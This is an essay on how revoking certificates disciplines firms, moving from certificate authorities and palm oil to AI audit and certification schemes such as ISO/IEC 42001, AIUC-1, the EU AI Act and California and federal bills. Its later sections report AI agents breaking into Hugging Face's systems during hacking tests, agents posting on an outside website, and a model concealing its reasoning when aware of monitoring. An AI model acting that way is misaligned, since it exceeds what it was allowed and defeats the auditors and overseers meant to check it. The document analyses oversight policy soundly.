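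Google withdrew trust from Symantec's certificates in stages, because a large share of the web's secure sites used them and a sudden change would have caused problems for their visitors. Its Chrome browser stopped trusting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018, about nineteen months after the first proposal. By then Symantec had left the certificate business, which it agreed in August 2017 to sell to DigiCert, a smaller competitor, for $950m in cash and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert. DigiCert replaced customers' certificates with ones that browsers would accept.

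Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established authority. It cited years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. That spring, Entrust had been slow to withdraw thousands of faulty certificates, saying that replacing them quickly would disrupt its customers. Mozilla and Apple followed. The ban took effect in November, but customers could keep using existing certificates until they expired.

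Entrust first arranged to sell certificates issued by another authority, then in January 2025 sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor. Entrust and Symantec both had other products and stayed in business. An authority that sold only certificates would probably not have survived being dropped by the browsers. In 2011, hackers used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue false certificates. The browsers dropped DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

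### The cases in the formula

The table applies the formula p × r × L > C to each case.

| Case | p: chance of being found out | r: chance of losing approval once found out | L: cost of losing approval | C: cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Uncertain; it took a campaign group's complaint | High under the panel of 2016, but only for a suspension | Large Western buyers, with about 7.5% of operating earnings at risk | Low for the peatland; unknown for the rest |
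| Nissan | Near zero for ISO auditors, because foremen hid the trainees | High after the ministry's visit | No visible loss from the certificate itself | About a hundred more inspectors |
| Heartland | Low before the breach; near certain after it | High after a breach | Small next to the cost of the breach | Stronger security; amount unknown |
| Symantec and Entrust | High, because outsiders could search public logs | High only after repeated failures | The whole public certificate business | Closer supervision and prompt withdrawal of faulty certificates |

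L and C can be roughly estimated for IOI. Its plantations earned RM842m in the year to June 2016 from about 179,000 hectares, or RM4,700 a hectare. At that rate, the 141 hectares of peatland would earn about RM0.7m a year. Losing 7.5% of its operating earnings for just the length of the suspension would have cost IOI about RM38m, more than fifty years of profit from the peatland. A firm that weighed only these costs would have left the peatland alone if it saw even a 2% chance each year of a similar suspension.

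IOI cleared it anyway. This comparison probably understates C, because IOI also cleared other land without permission and the panel's letter doesn't give the area. But before RSPO reformed its complaints procedure, IOI had good reason to think the chance was well below 2%. Until 2013, an executive board dominated by plantation companies ruled on complaints, and IOI had a seat on it. Eric Wakker of Aidenvironment told Reuters that the IOI case took six years. The managers in Indonesia may never have thought about the food companies in Europe.

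The comparison is similar for Nissan. If each of the 107 extra inspectors cost ¥10m a year (a generous guess), following the rules would have cost about ¥1.1bn a year. The ¥39.6bn Nissan lost in one quarter would have covered this for more than 35 years. But that loss came from breaking the ministry's rules, and the ISO certificate alone gave Nissan almost no reason to hire the inspectors.

In three of the four cases, the failing came to light through a campaign group, a ministry or a gang of hackers rather than the auditors responsible for certification. In the fourth, auditors kept approving Symantec while browser makers and outside researchers found the problems. Better auditing would have helped all these firms' customers, but a certifier doesn't need to find every failing itself if it will act on evidence from others, as RSPO's panel and the browser makers did.

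### Does a gatekeeper have to act at once?

These cases support the view that losing a certificate hurts a company only when a gatekeeper acts on the loss, but they don't show that the gatekeeper must act at once. Food companies dropped IOI, browsers shut out Symantec and Entrust, and all three firms lost business as a result. Visa kept Heartland on its network, and no gatekeeper in Japan seems to have cared whether Nissan's plants had ISO 9001 certificates.

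Companies can respond to the threat of losing certification before they feel its full effects. Symantec's loss was the most complete of these cases, and Google took nineteen months to finish removing it. But Symantec agreed to sell the business within five months of the first proposal, while Chrome still trusted every certificate it had issued. Its managers were responding to what they expected Google to do. IOI similarly dropped its lawsuit and promised to adopt a stricter standard before the worst of the damage had reached its accounts.

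Delay can make a threat more credible. If Google's only choice had been to break a large share of the secure web overnight, it might have kept tolerating Symantec, much as London juries acquitted people they didn't want to hang. Google instead phased out the old certificates, which gave websites time to find a new supplier and left Symantec with most of the harm. It did the same with Entrust by continuing to trust existing certificates.

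How quickly buyers can change suppliers matters if a firm can regain its approval quickly. A buyer who needs six months to switch won't act on a seven-week suspension, and the suspended firm knows this. Many of IOI's customers could leave within weeks, partly because other producers sold certified oil. But buyers in China and India, which together accounted for 30% of the world's palm oil imports, did not ask for RSPO certificates, so a company that sold only to them could have ignored the suspension.

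Buyers can also stay away after a firm regains its certificate. RSPO reinstated IOI in August 2016, but campaign groups wanted further action, and Greenpeace protested in Rotterdam. RSPO defended its procedure and said that any further sanction would depend on evidence before its panel. Some customers evidently gave more weight to the campaigners than to the certificate. If buyers judge suppliers for themselves, revocation and reinstatement matter mainly as information.

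### Why these cases aren't typical

These cases are well known because something went badly wrong and journalists or analysts wrote about it. A heating company that loses ISO 9001 and keeps all its customers doesn't make the news, so these cases overstate the usual consequences of losing a certificate. The Portuguese accounts, despite their gaps, are a better guide to what happens when an ordinary firm lets its certificate go.

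Even among these cases, the consequences were much less serious when the certificate was more like the valve maker's. Symantec and Entrust needed the browsers' trust to have a product. IOI needed certification to sell to some of its customers. Nissan, the only one with a revoked ISO 9001 certificate, was back in production within a week. A valve maker whose biggest customer insists on ISO 9001 would be in a position closer to IOI's than to Nissan's, so its managers would learn more by asking that customer what it would do if the certificate were revoked than by looking up either company's share price.

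Famous cases may still change how other firms behave. Felda Global Ventures, then the world's third-largest plantation company, gave up the RSPO certificates of all 58 of its mills after IOI was suspended, saying it needed to clean up its supply chain before applying again. The withdrawal was voluntary, but the threat of suspension may well have caused it. It doesn't show whether Felda's plantations treated forests better while they had no certificate to lose. Entrust had watched the browsers push Symantec out of the same business seven years earlier, but it still left thousands of faulty certificates in use because replacing them would have annoyed its customers.

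## What certificates can an AI developer lose today?

Anthropic could lose its main AI certificate and still sell Claude, its family of AI models, to all its current customers. No American law requires a developer to hold a certificate before releasing a model. The European Union comes closest to requiring one, for a narrow group of AI systems. American lawmakers have concentrated on the auditors, so under several of the new laws only the auditor has an approval to lose.

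### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so a certificate covers how an organisation assesses the risks of its AI, tests and monitors its systems, and decides who is responsible. As with ISO 9001, the certifier doesn't vouch for the product, in this case the model.

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier AI labs to hold one. IBM's certificate covers the management system for its open-source Granite language models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). Stackposture (2026), a small website that tracks software companies' credentials, lists OpenAI as a holder. Anaplan, a software company, also names Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and calls the list short compared with the number of companies releasing AI features.

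Schellman, an American audit firm that the accreditation body ANAB had accredited, issued Anthropic's certificate. If the certificate follows the usual three-year cycle, it will be due for renewal around the start of 2028. When Schellman issued it, there were no international rules specific to AI audits. ISO (2025) published them in July 2025 as ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

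The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces clauses from both the general rules for certifiers and the new rules for those that certify AI management systems. The general rules already barred certifiers from advising clients on the management system they audit. The new rules also bar them from advising ISO/IEC 42001 clients on information security, data protection or risk management, and from recommending particular AI products. Certifiers may not carry out these clients' internal audits either, even if they call them "inspections" or "assessments".

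Every auditor on the team needs some knowledge of AI. The team as a whole has to be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed, which helps in deciding whether a developer should keep its certificate. The people who make the certification decision and those who hear appeals need the same knowledge.

Certifiers must also have insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to their clients' annual revenue, so certifying a leading AI developer requires much more cover than certifying a small software firm. The clause concerns damage from breaches of the certifier's and client's organisational duties under the standard. It excludes product liability, so victims of a disaster caused by a certified company's model could not rely on this insurance.

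ISO/IEC 42006 has a clause on suspension and withdrawal, but certifiers set out the practical details in their own policies. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* commits the firm to suspending clients that don't meet the conditions of certification. Suspensions appear in a public directory searchable by company name or certificate number. Schellman does not publish complaints about its clients unless a court requires it to.

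The certifier DNV has a longer list of grounds for suspension. For example, it may suspend a client that has not implemented a major part of its system, or whose system no longer matches the organisation, perhaps after an acquisition. AI developers grow and reorganise quickly, so they could be suspended on the second ground without having neglected safety. DNV's general test is that a system has "persistently and seriously" failed, whereas the ISO rulebook requires suspension if a system has failed persistently or seriously. Read literally, DNV's test is more lenient, although some of DNV's examples could describe a single lapse.

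DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* lets it withdraw a certificate at once in a serious case, or just warn the client that it is considering a suspension.

There seems to be no public report of a certifier revoking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This is weak evidence of how strict certifiers are. The standard dates from December 2023, so even the earliest holders have barely had time to complete one three-year cycle, and a revocation might go unnoticed unless somebody searched the right directory. Certificates also appear in other registries. For example, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has included Anthropic's certificate since 21 October 2025. A buyer who checked one of these registries would learn of a revocation only after the registry's owner updated the entry.

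A developer that lost the certificate would have to stop advertising it and explain the loss to any customer whose purchasing rules mention it. A bank or a hospital might well have such rules. Customers who buy a model because it is the best available would probably not react, just as Nissan's customers didn't when its factories lost ISO 9001 certification.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as answering customers or changing records. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. A certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months. Because it requires tests of the agent itself, AIUC-1 is closer to a product certificate than ISO/IEC 42001 is.

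According to *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion piece (Desai, 2026), AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer the certificate together with SOC 2, an accountant's examination of how a service company protects its customers' data. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial reason to welcome more of it.

Quarterly tests should raise p, the chance that somebody finds a fault. Suppose one test has a 0.2 chance of exposing a dangerous agent. Four independent tests a year would raise this to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. If the tester repeats the same questions, an agent that passes in March will probably pass in June too, and p will stay close to 0.2.

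An AIUC-1 certificate also expires within a year unless the holder earns a new one, so a certifier reluctant to revoke it can decline to renew it instead. If an ISO certifier does nothing after a bad surveillance audit, the certificate stays in force until the three-year cycle ends. How much a failed quarterly test worries an AIUC-1 holder will depend on how long it has to fix the agent before losing the certificate.

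No law requires AIUC-1, so a company that lost the certificate would mainly lose business customers who had asked for it. It might also pay more for insurance if its insurer relied on the certificate. The certificate holder will often be a company that builds an agent on another company's model. If an update to the model makes the agent fail its next test, the agent's maker bears the loss, and the model's developer learns of it only if the agent's maker complains.

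### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's certificate is the only one in this group whose loss can make a sale illegal. It comes from a notified body, an organisation that an EU government designates to check products against EU law. TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for PIP's breast implants. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and up to four years for other high-risk systems. The notified body can extend it after a new assessment.

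If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must give the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) a deadline to correct the failing. If the provider misses the deadline, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem. The provider can appeal. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, warns that using the wrong template or an outdated translation leads to "instant invalidation", but this is hard to reconcile with the notified body's duty to act proportionately and allow time for correction.

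A provider that loses a certificate its system needs can no longer lawfully put that system on the EU market. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can also bring a fine of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, L could therefore be very large.

But few AI systems need the certificate. The Act requires it for AI in products that already need an outside assessment under EU law, and for some biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, when the provider has not fully applied the official European standards. Providers of most other high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, assess their own systems. A general-purpose model like Claude or GPT doesn't need a certificate, although its developer has other duties under the Act. A leading AI developer would need one only if it sold, say, a medical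 device or a facial recognition system.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On the postponed timetable, no provider would need an Article 44 certificate before the end of 2027.

### How California dropped its certificate

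California's SB 813 at one point proposed a certificate that an AI model could lose. The Senate's floor analysis from January 2026 describes a state commission that would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each IVO would certify AI models and applications that met its requirements and "decertify" those that didn't. Decertification would be a form of revocation, since the IVO would be acting for cause. Before designating an IVO, the commission would have to consider whether the IVO's plan would ensure acceptable mitigation of the risks from the models it verified.

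By June, the bill no longer included the certificate. According to an Assembly committee's analysis, auditors would instead assess AI systems against two levels of state standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for advanced safety. The version Newsom signed in September dropped both the standards and the commission.

| | January 2026 | June 2026 | Signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
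| Body in charge | New AI commission | New AI commission, in a different state agency | Government Operations Agency |
| What auditors examine | AI models and applications | AI systems and models, against state standards | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| What a developer receives | A certificate | An audit result | An audit result, if it chooses to have an audit |
| What someone can lose | A model's certificate | An auditor's registration | An IVO's designation |

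The second row may matter most. In January the state was planning something like a product certificate, but the signed law defines an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company has put in place for its AI, much as an ISO auditor examines how a firm makes its valves. IVOs must also show expertise in assessing the risks of the AI itself, so they may look at models too, but developers don't have to let them.

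According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and people disagree about which risks matter most. An IVO that revoked a model's certificate because of a poor test could seriously harm a developer that had done nothing wrong.

The January bill is unclear about what a developer would have lost along with the certificate. According to a note on costs in the analysis, the bill could lead to longer trials by creating a rebuttable presumption, which means that a court assumes something in one side's favour until the other side disproves it. If a certified developer were sued after its model helped someone attack a hospital's network, the court might start by assuming that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the patients would have to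 prove otherwise. A developer that lost its certificate would then lose this defence too.

But the presumption doesn't appear in the same document's list of what the bill would do. In the note on costs, the state's Department of Justice also designates "MROs", while in the list the commission designates IVOs. The note was probably left over from an earlier draft, and the presumption may have been dropped by January. TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill, complained that it lacked clear incentives. If there was no presumption, TechNet had a point, because developers would have had little reason to get a certificate or worry about losing one.

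The signed law gives audits a modest role in court. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done under a standard the state identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to GovBuddy's copy of the law. Both sides could argue about how much the audit proves, and neither would start with an advantage. The law also rules out liability based solely on failing to comply with one of those standards.

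The state still has to write its procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. Besides conflicts of interest and false statements, it must consider poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. The law does not cancel audits that an IVO completed before losing its designation. But if a developer relied on one of those audits in court, the patients' lawyers would point out that the auditor had since lost its designation.

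### Auditors' registers and compulsory audits

California's companion law, AB 1405, may threaten auditors more than SB 813 does. It sets standards for auditors' independence and transparency, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). It also bars anyone who isn't on its registry from offering or conducting AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An auditor that lost its IVO designation could presumably keep working as an ordinary registered auditor, but one that couldn't register would have no AI audit business in California.

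Illinois, by contrast, made audits compulsory without creating a certificate. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The law also covers what auditors may see, how long developers must keep the results and what they must publish. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Developers can't pass or fail these audits the way an ISO applicant can. If the auditor finds that a developer ignored its own safety framework, the developer has to publish a bad report but doesn't lose a certificate.

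Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how to license independent AI auditors, so legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The federal bill

The most detailed proposal in Washington is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July draft bill from Rep. Jay Obernolte. The Department of Commerce would license IVOs, and developers with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in spending on AI development over three years would have to hire one. Smaller frontier developers that had spent at least $1bn would not need an IVO, but they would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

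An IVO would judge whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1bn of property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as the model helping with a biological weapon.

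The IVO would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it would correct any failings, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether those corrections were enough. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The IVO issues no certificate, but it has a duty similar to revoking one. If new information shows that an earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer holds, the IVO must tell the government and the developer within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend work on the model, stop offering it to customers or stop using it internally. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also apply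 to modified versions, so the developer couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

This separates the finding from the penalty, as in Gujarat. A developer that withheld records from its IVO or missed a deadline could face a smaller penalty, a fine of up to $1m for each day the violation continued.

Large developers would also need a current disclosure statement on file before they could develop or deploy a frontier model. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement contains little beyond ownership and contact details, and the registration clause gives no power to refuse or cancel it.

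The IVO has more to lose. The government would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to have unacceptable risks, unless the IVO had spotted the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. An IVO that kept quiet to please its client would risk its whole business in the field. The government would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete.

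However, the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Under that rule, TÜV Rheinland would have had little to fear from lawsuits over PIP's implants. Keeping IVOs honest would therefore depend almost entirely on licensing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to go further than the bill. In June 2026 he proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes his view that the release of models that fall short should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Under his proposal, developers would have a full approval to lose, comparable to an aircraft maker's type certificate.

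The Trump administration's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order expressly doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. They add that developers who stay out of the scheme may find it harder to win government contracts or to become one of the "trusted partners" that receive new models first. A developer that fell out with the government could lose the same advantages without any formal decision it could appeal against.

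### The White House accord

Six companies made broader promises on 29 September 2026, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each frontier developer should have:

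- internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) also summed up its terms as self-policing in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

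In December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

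Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Firms like hers already follow the rules she is arguing for, and Schellman would be a natural candidate for the audits, but her criticism is still sound. California's registry might fill part of the gap for audits done there.

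No one can revoke anything under the accord. A signatory that fired its auditor after a bad report would face embarrassment, awkward questions from its board, and perhaps a worse relationship with the White House.

The table compares the schemes by what somebody could lose and what would happen next.

| Scheme | What could be lost, and by whom | Term or frequency | What the loss would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
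| ISO/IEC 42001 | A developer's certificate for its AI management system | Three years, with yearly audits | An end to advertising the certificate, and lost sales if customers require it; the developer can keep selling its models |
| AIUC-1 | A company's certificate for an AI agent | 12 months, with tests at least every three | Lost business customers and possibly dearer insurance; the company can keep selling the agent |
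| EU AI Act, Article 44 | A provider's certificate for certain high-risk systems | Up to four or five years | A ban on putting the system on the EU market, and possible fines |
| California SB 813, January 2026 version (never law) | A model's or application's certificate | No term in the Senate's summary | Unclear; possibly a weaker defence in court |
| California SB 813, as signed | An IVO's designation | No fixed term; yearly reports | No state recognition for the auditor; its clients' audits may count for less in court |
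| California AB 1405 | An auditor's place on the state registry | Continuous | No AI audit business in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | Yearly audits from 2028 | A bad audit leads to publication, not revocation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An IVO's federal licence | Reports at least every six months | Clients have to find another IVO; developers separately face fines and orders suspending a model |
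| White House accord | Nothing | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for the audit | Embarrassment for a company that breaks its promise |

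## Would revocation discipline AI developers?

There is no public record of a leading AI developer losing a certificate for cause, so nobody has seen how one would respond to the threat. The best alternative is to use the valve maker's formula for a developer and ask how far the older evidence applies to each of its four quantities.

### What the threat might be worth

Anthropic reported revenue of $17bn for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68bn a year at that rate. Everything else in this illustration is invented. Suppose Anthropic held a certificate covering Claude, and that losing it would cost 1% of a year's revenue, or $680m. If its auditors and certifier were like the valve maker's, with p at 0.5 and r at 0.05, the expected loss from ignoring the standard would be 0.025 × $680m, or about $17m a year.

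Following the standard might mean delaying one new model a year by a month while testers finish their work. If the delay cut that month's revenue by 1%, the developer would lose about $57m. That is more than three times the expected loss from revocation, so a developer that cared only about money would ignore the standard.

| Share of a year's revenue lost through revocation | L | Expected loss if p × r is 0.025 | p × r needed to outweigh a $57m delay |
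|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.68bn | $17m | 0.083 |
| 5% | $3.4bn | $85m | 0.017 |
| 20% | $13.6bn | $340m | 0.004 |

With 5% of revenue at stake, the threat would work even with a lenient certifier. But the cost of delay is as uncertain as L. If the month's delay sent customers to a rival's newer model and cost 10% of that month's revenue, C would be about $570m, and the threat would fail even in the bottom row at a p × r of 0.025.

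### Would auditors notice a failing?

An AI model may change more between audits than the valve maker's gauges do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust their models and people use them in new ways. An ISO auditor who visits once a year would mostly judge how the developer is run, which changes more slowly.

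Brundage and colleagues would keep periodic audits for areas such as governance and safety culture, and add a review after each major release or serious incident, with automated monitoring in between. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they no longer held. That could help with r as well as p, because a certifier reluctant to revoke a finding would not have to.

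Under the 2025 version of SB 813, each certifier would have set its own threshold for when an updated model needed a new certificate. A developer that updates its models often would have had a reason to choose the certifier with the highest threshold.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In a September letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited the company's own disclosure that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when aware of monitoring. Nissan's foremen had to move the trainees out of sight whenever auditors came, but a model that behaved well only under test could mislead auditors without anyone at the developer intending it. This means p could be low even at an honest firm, a case the evidence from factories doesn't cover.

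Outsiders sometimes catch what auditors miss, as they did with Symantec. According to Blumenthal's letter, researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the posts.

### An assessor that depended on the developer

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation unusually clearly.

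The three spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms.

METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. Stan (2026) writes in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model they used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that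 the investigators warned that using the credits could weaken the inquiry.

In a footnote to their report, METR's investigators say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls they made in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR received no fee, but it needed developers to keep letting it in, which put it under pressure similar to that on a certifier who worries about losing a client's fees. Having someone other than the developer pay assessors would not remove that pressure while access remains voluntary.

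The inquiry still produced many findings unflattering to OpenAI, including an estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. After the investigators raised questions and noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. Blumenthal, relying on The New York Times, complained that OpenAI had allowed data on only one week. That's a little unfair, since the scope covered 18 days and the investigators chose to focus on the last seven. But the posts on the German website went on for weeks, and a developer that picks the dates can leave out part of a failing without hiding any documents.

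Permanent access for outside evaluators would be better. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Anthropic has since said that it can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions, which answers part of the criticism. But Anthropic could still end the evaluators' access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

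### Would anyone revoke?

A certifier of AI developers would have the same conflict of interest as a certifier of factories, and probably a worse one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States. A certifier that revoked one lab's certificate would lose about a fifth of its possible clients at the frontier, whereas the valve maker's certifier would lose one of perhaps thousands. But a certifier with five famous clients can't expect a scandal at one of them to go unnoticed.

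Competent auditors are scarce too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described outside assessment of frontier models as relatively new, with few organisations doing it. Trade groups opposing a bill called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Panellists at the *Congressional Briefing* run by Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, said that independent assessors already evaluate AI systems in use but are badly short of resources.

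A shortage of auditors would help in one respect, because a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor if only three are competent. But it would also make the auditors hard to discipline. If a government cancelled the licence of one of the three, some developers would be left without an auditor, so the government might put up with poor work, and developers would know this.

Jurors, nursing home regulators and hospital accreditors are reluctant to use their harshest penalties, and that reluctance should carry over fully to revoking an AI developer's certification. Officials who see AI as a race against other countries are unlikely to want to stop one of their own leading firms. Revocation would also hurt the businesses and public agencies that use the firm's models. Concern about similar harm is why Google took nineteen months to withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates.

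AI regulators may be more willing to refuse approval before a release than to withdraw it afterwards, because nobody depends on a model that isn't on sale yet. If they refuse a new model, customers can keep using the old one, which is much less disruptive than closing the only hospital in town. This is a guess from the older cases, none of which compares the two.

### Who would act on the loss?

L depends on how customers respond. Food companies could drop IOI within weeks because other producers sold certified oil. Business customers could switch AI models at least as easily where several are good enough for the job, but they might not choose to. A bank might have to switch if its purchasing rules required a certificate, but a software firm that prefers Claude for writing code has no such reason.

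Insurers could also respond to a revocation by charging more or refusing cover. They are still asking regulators whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle the question. If insurers exclude AI harm altogether, revocation will not affect premiums.

Revocation could have its greatest effect through the courts. The original version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage if a private certifier had approved the model at the time, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses that version. A developer that lost its certificate would also have lost this defence, which looks like the large L that a deterrent needs.

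Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, opposed the bill. It argued that courts can already consider good standards when they judge whether a company was careful, and that injured people should not lose their rights if a certifier sets bad ones. The formula supports the group's position. Suppose careless testing gives a developer a 1% chance each year of a $5bn judgment, an expected cost of $50m a year. With the legal shield, a careless developer pays nothing as long as it stays certified. Losing its certificate for three years would expose it to an expected cost of $150m. At a p × r of 0.025, the expected cost of revocation is less than $4m a year, compared with $50m a year without the shield.

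So the shield would reduce the financial incentive to be careful from $50m to $4m. It would also have covered businesses using the certified model. The Senate committee pointed out that these businesses would have been better off not looking for dangers, since a company that knew of one might appear to have acted intentionally.

The bill's author agreed in April 2025 to reduce the shield to a rebuttable presumption, and the signed law includes neither the shield nor the presumption. The lawyers' objection therefore no longer applies to SB 813, but it would apply to any later scheme that gives certified developers immunity.

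### The cost of waiting

A valve maker that follows the standard pays for technicians and gauges. For an AI developer, the main burden is delay, and how much that hurts depends on whether its rivals also wait. A lab that waits while four others release new models will lose some customers, but it won't fall behind them if they wait too.

A compulsory scheme covering every leading lab could therefore lower C as well as raise L. Short and Toffel's finding that American facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators also watched their competitors is consistent with this. A voluntary scheme lacks this advantage because the lab most tempted to rush can stay out. Even a compulsory American scheme would not bind developers in China.

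Some people expect the cost to be modest. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, told Fathom's briefing that companies respond very quickly to incentives and would very likely meet a clear definition of safety. The first claim is believable, but the second is harder to believe after the Greek manufacturers, who knew exactly what their auditors wanted and produced it at the last minute. AI developers could prepare for a clear definition of safety in the same way.

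### The case for certifying anyway

IVOs are based on regulatory markets, a proposal by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argued that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI and that the public can't rely on companies to regulate themselves. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which one, so the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would cancel the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes.

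Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents a milder version. The government still sets the outcomes and the verifiers still compete, but developers opt in to gain a trusted signal and more legal certainty. In terms of the formula, this is a big concession, because a developer can leave as soon as the rules become a burden, as many holders of ISO 9001 do. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, it can change its regulator but must always have one. Fathom also has a stake in the outcome. The California committee reported in 2025 that Fathom hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations were qualified.

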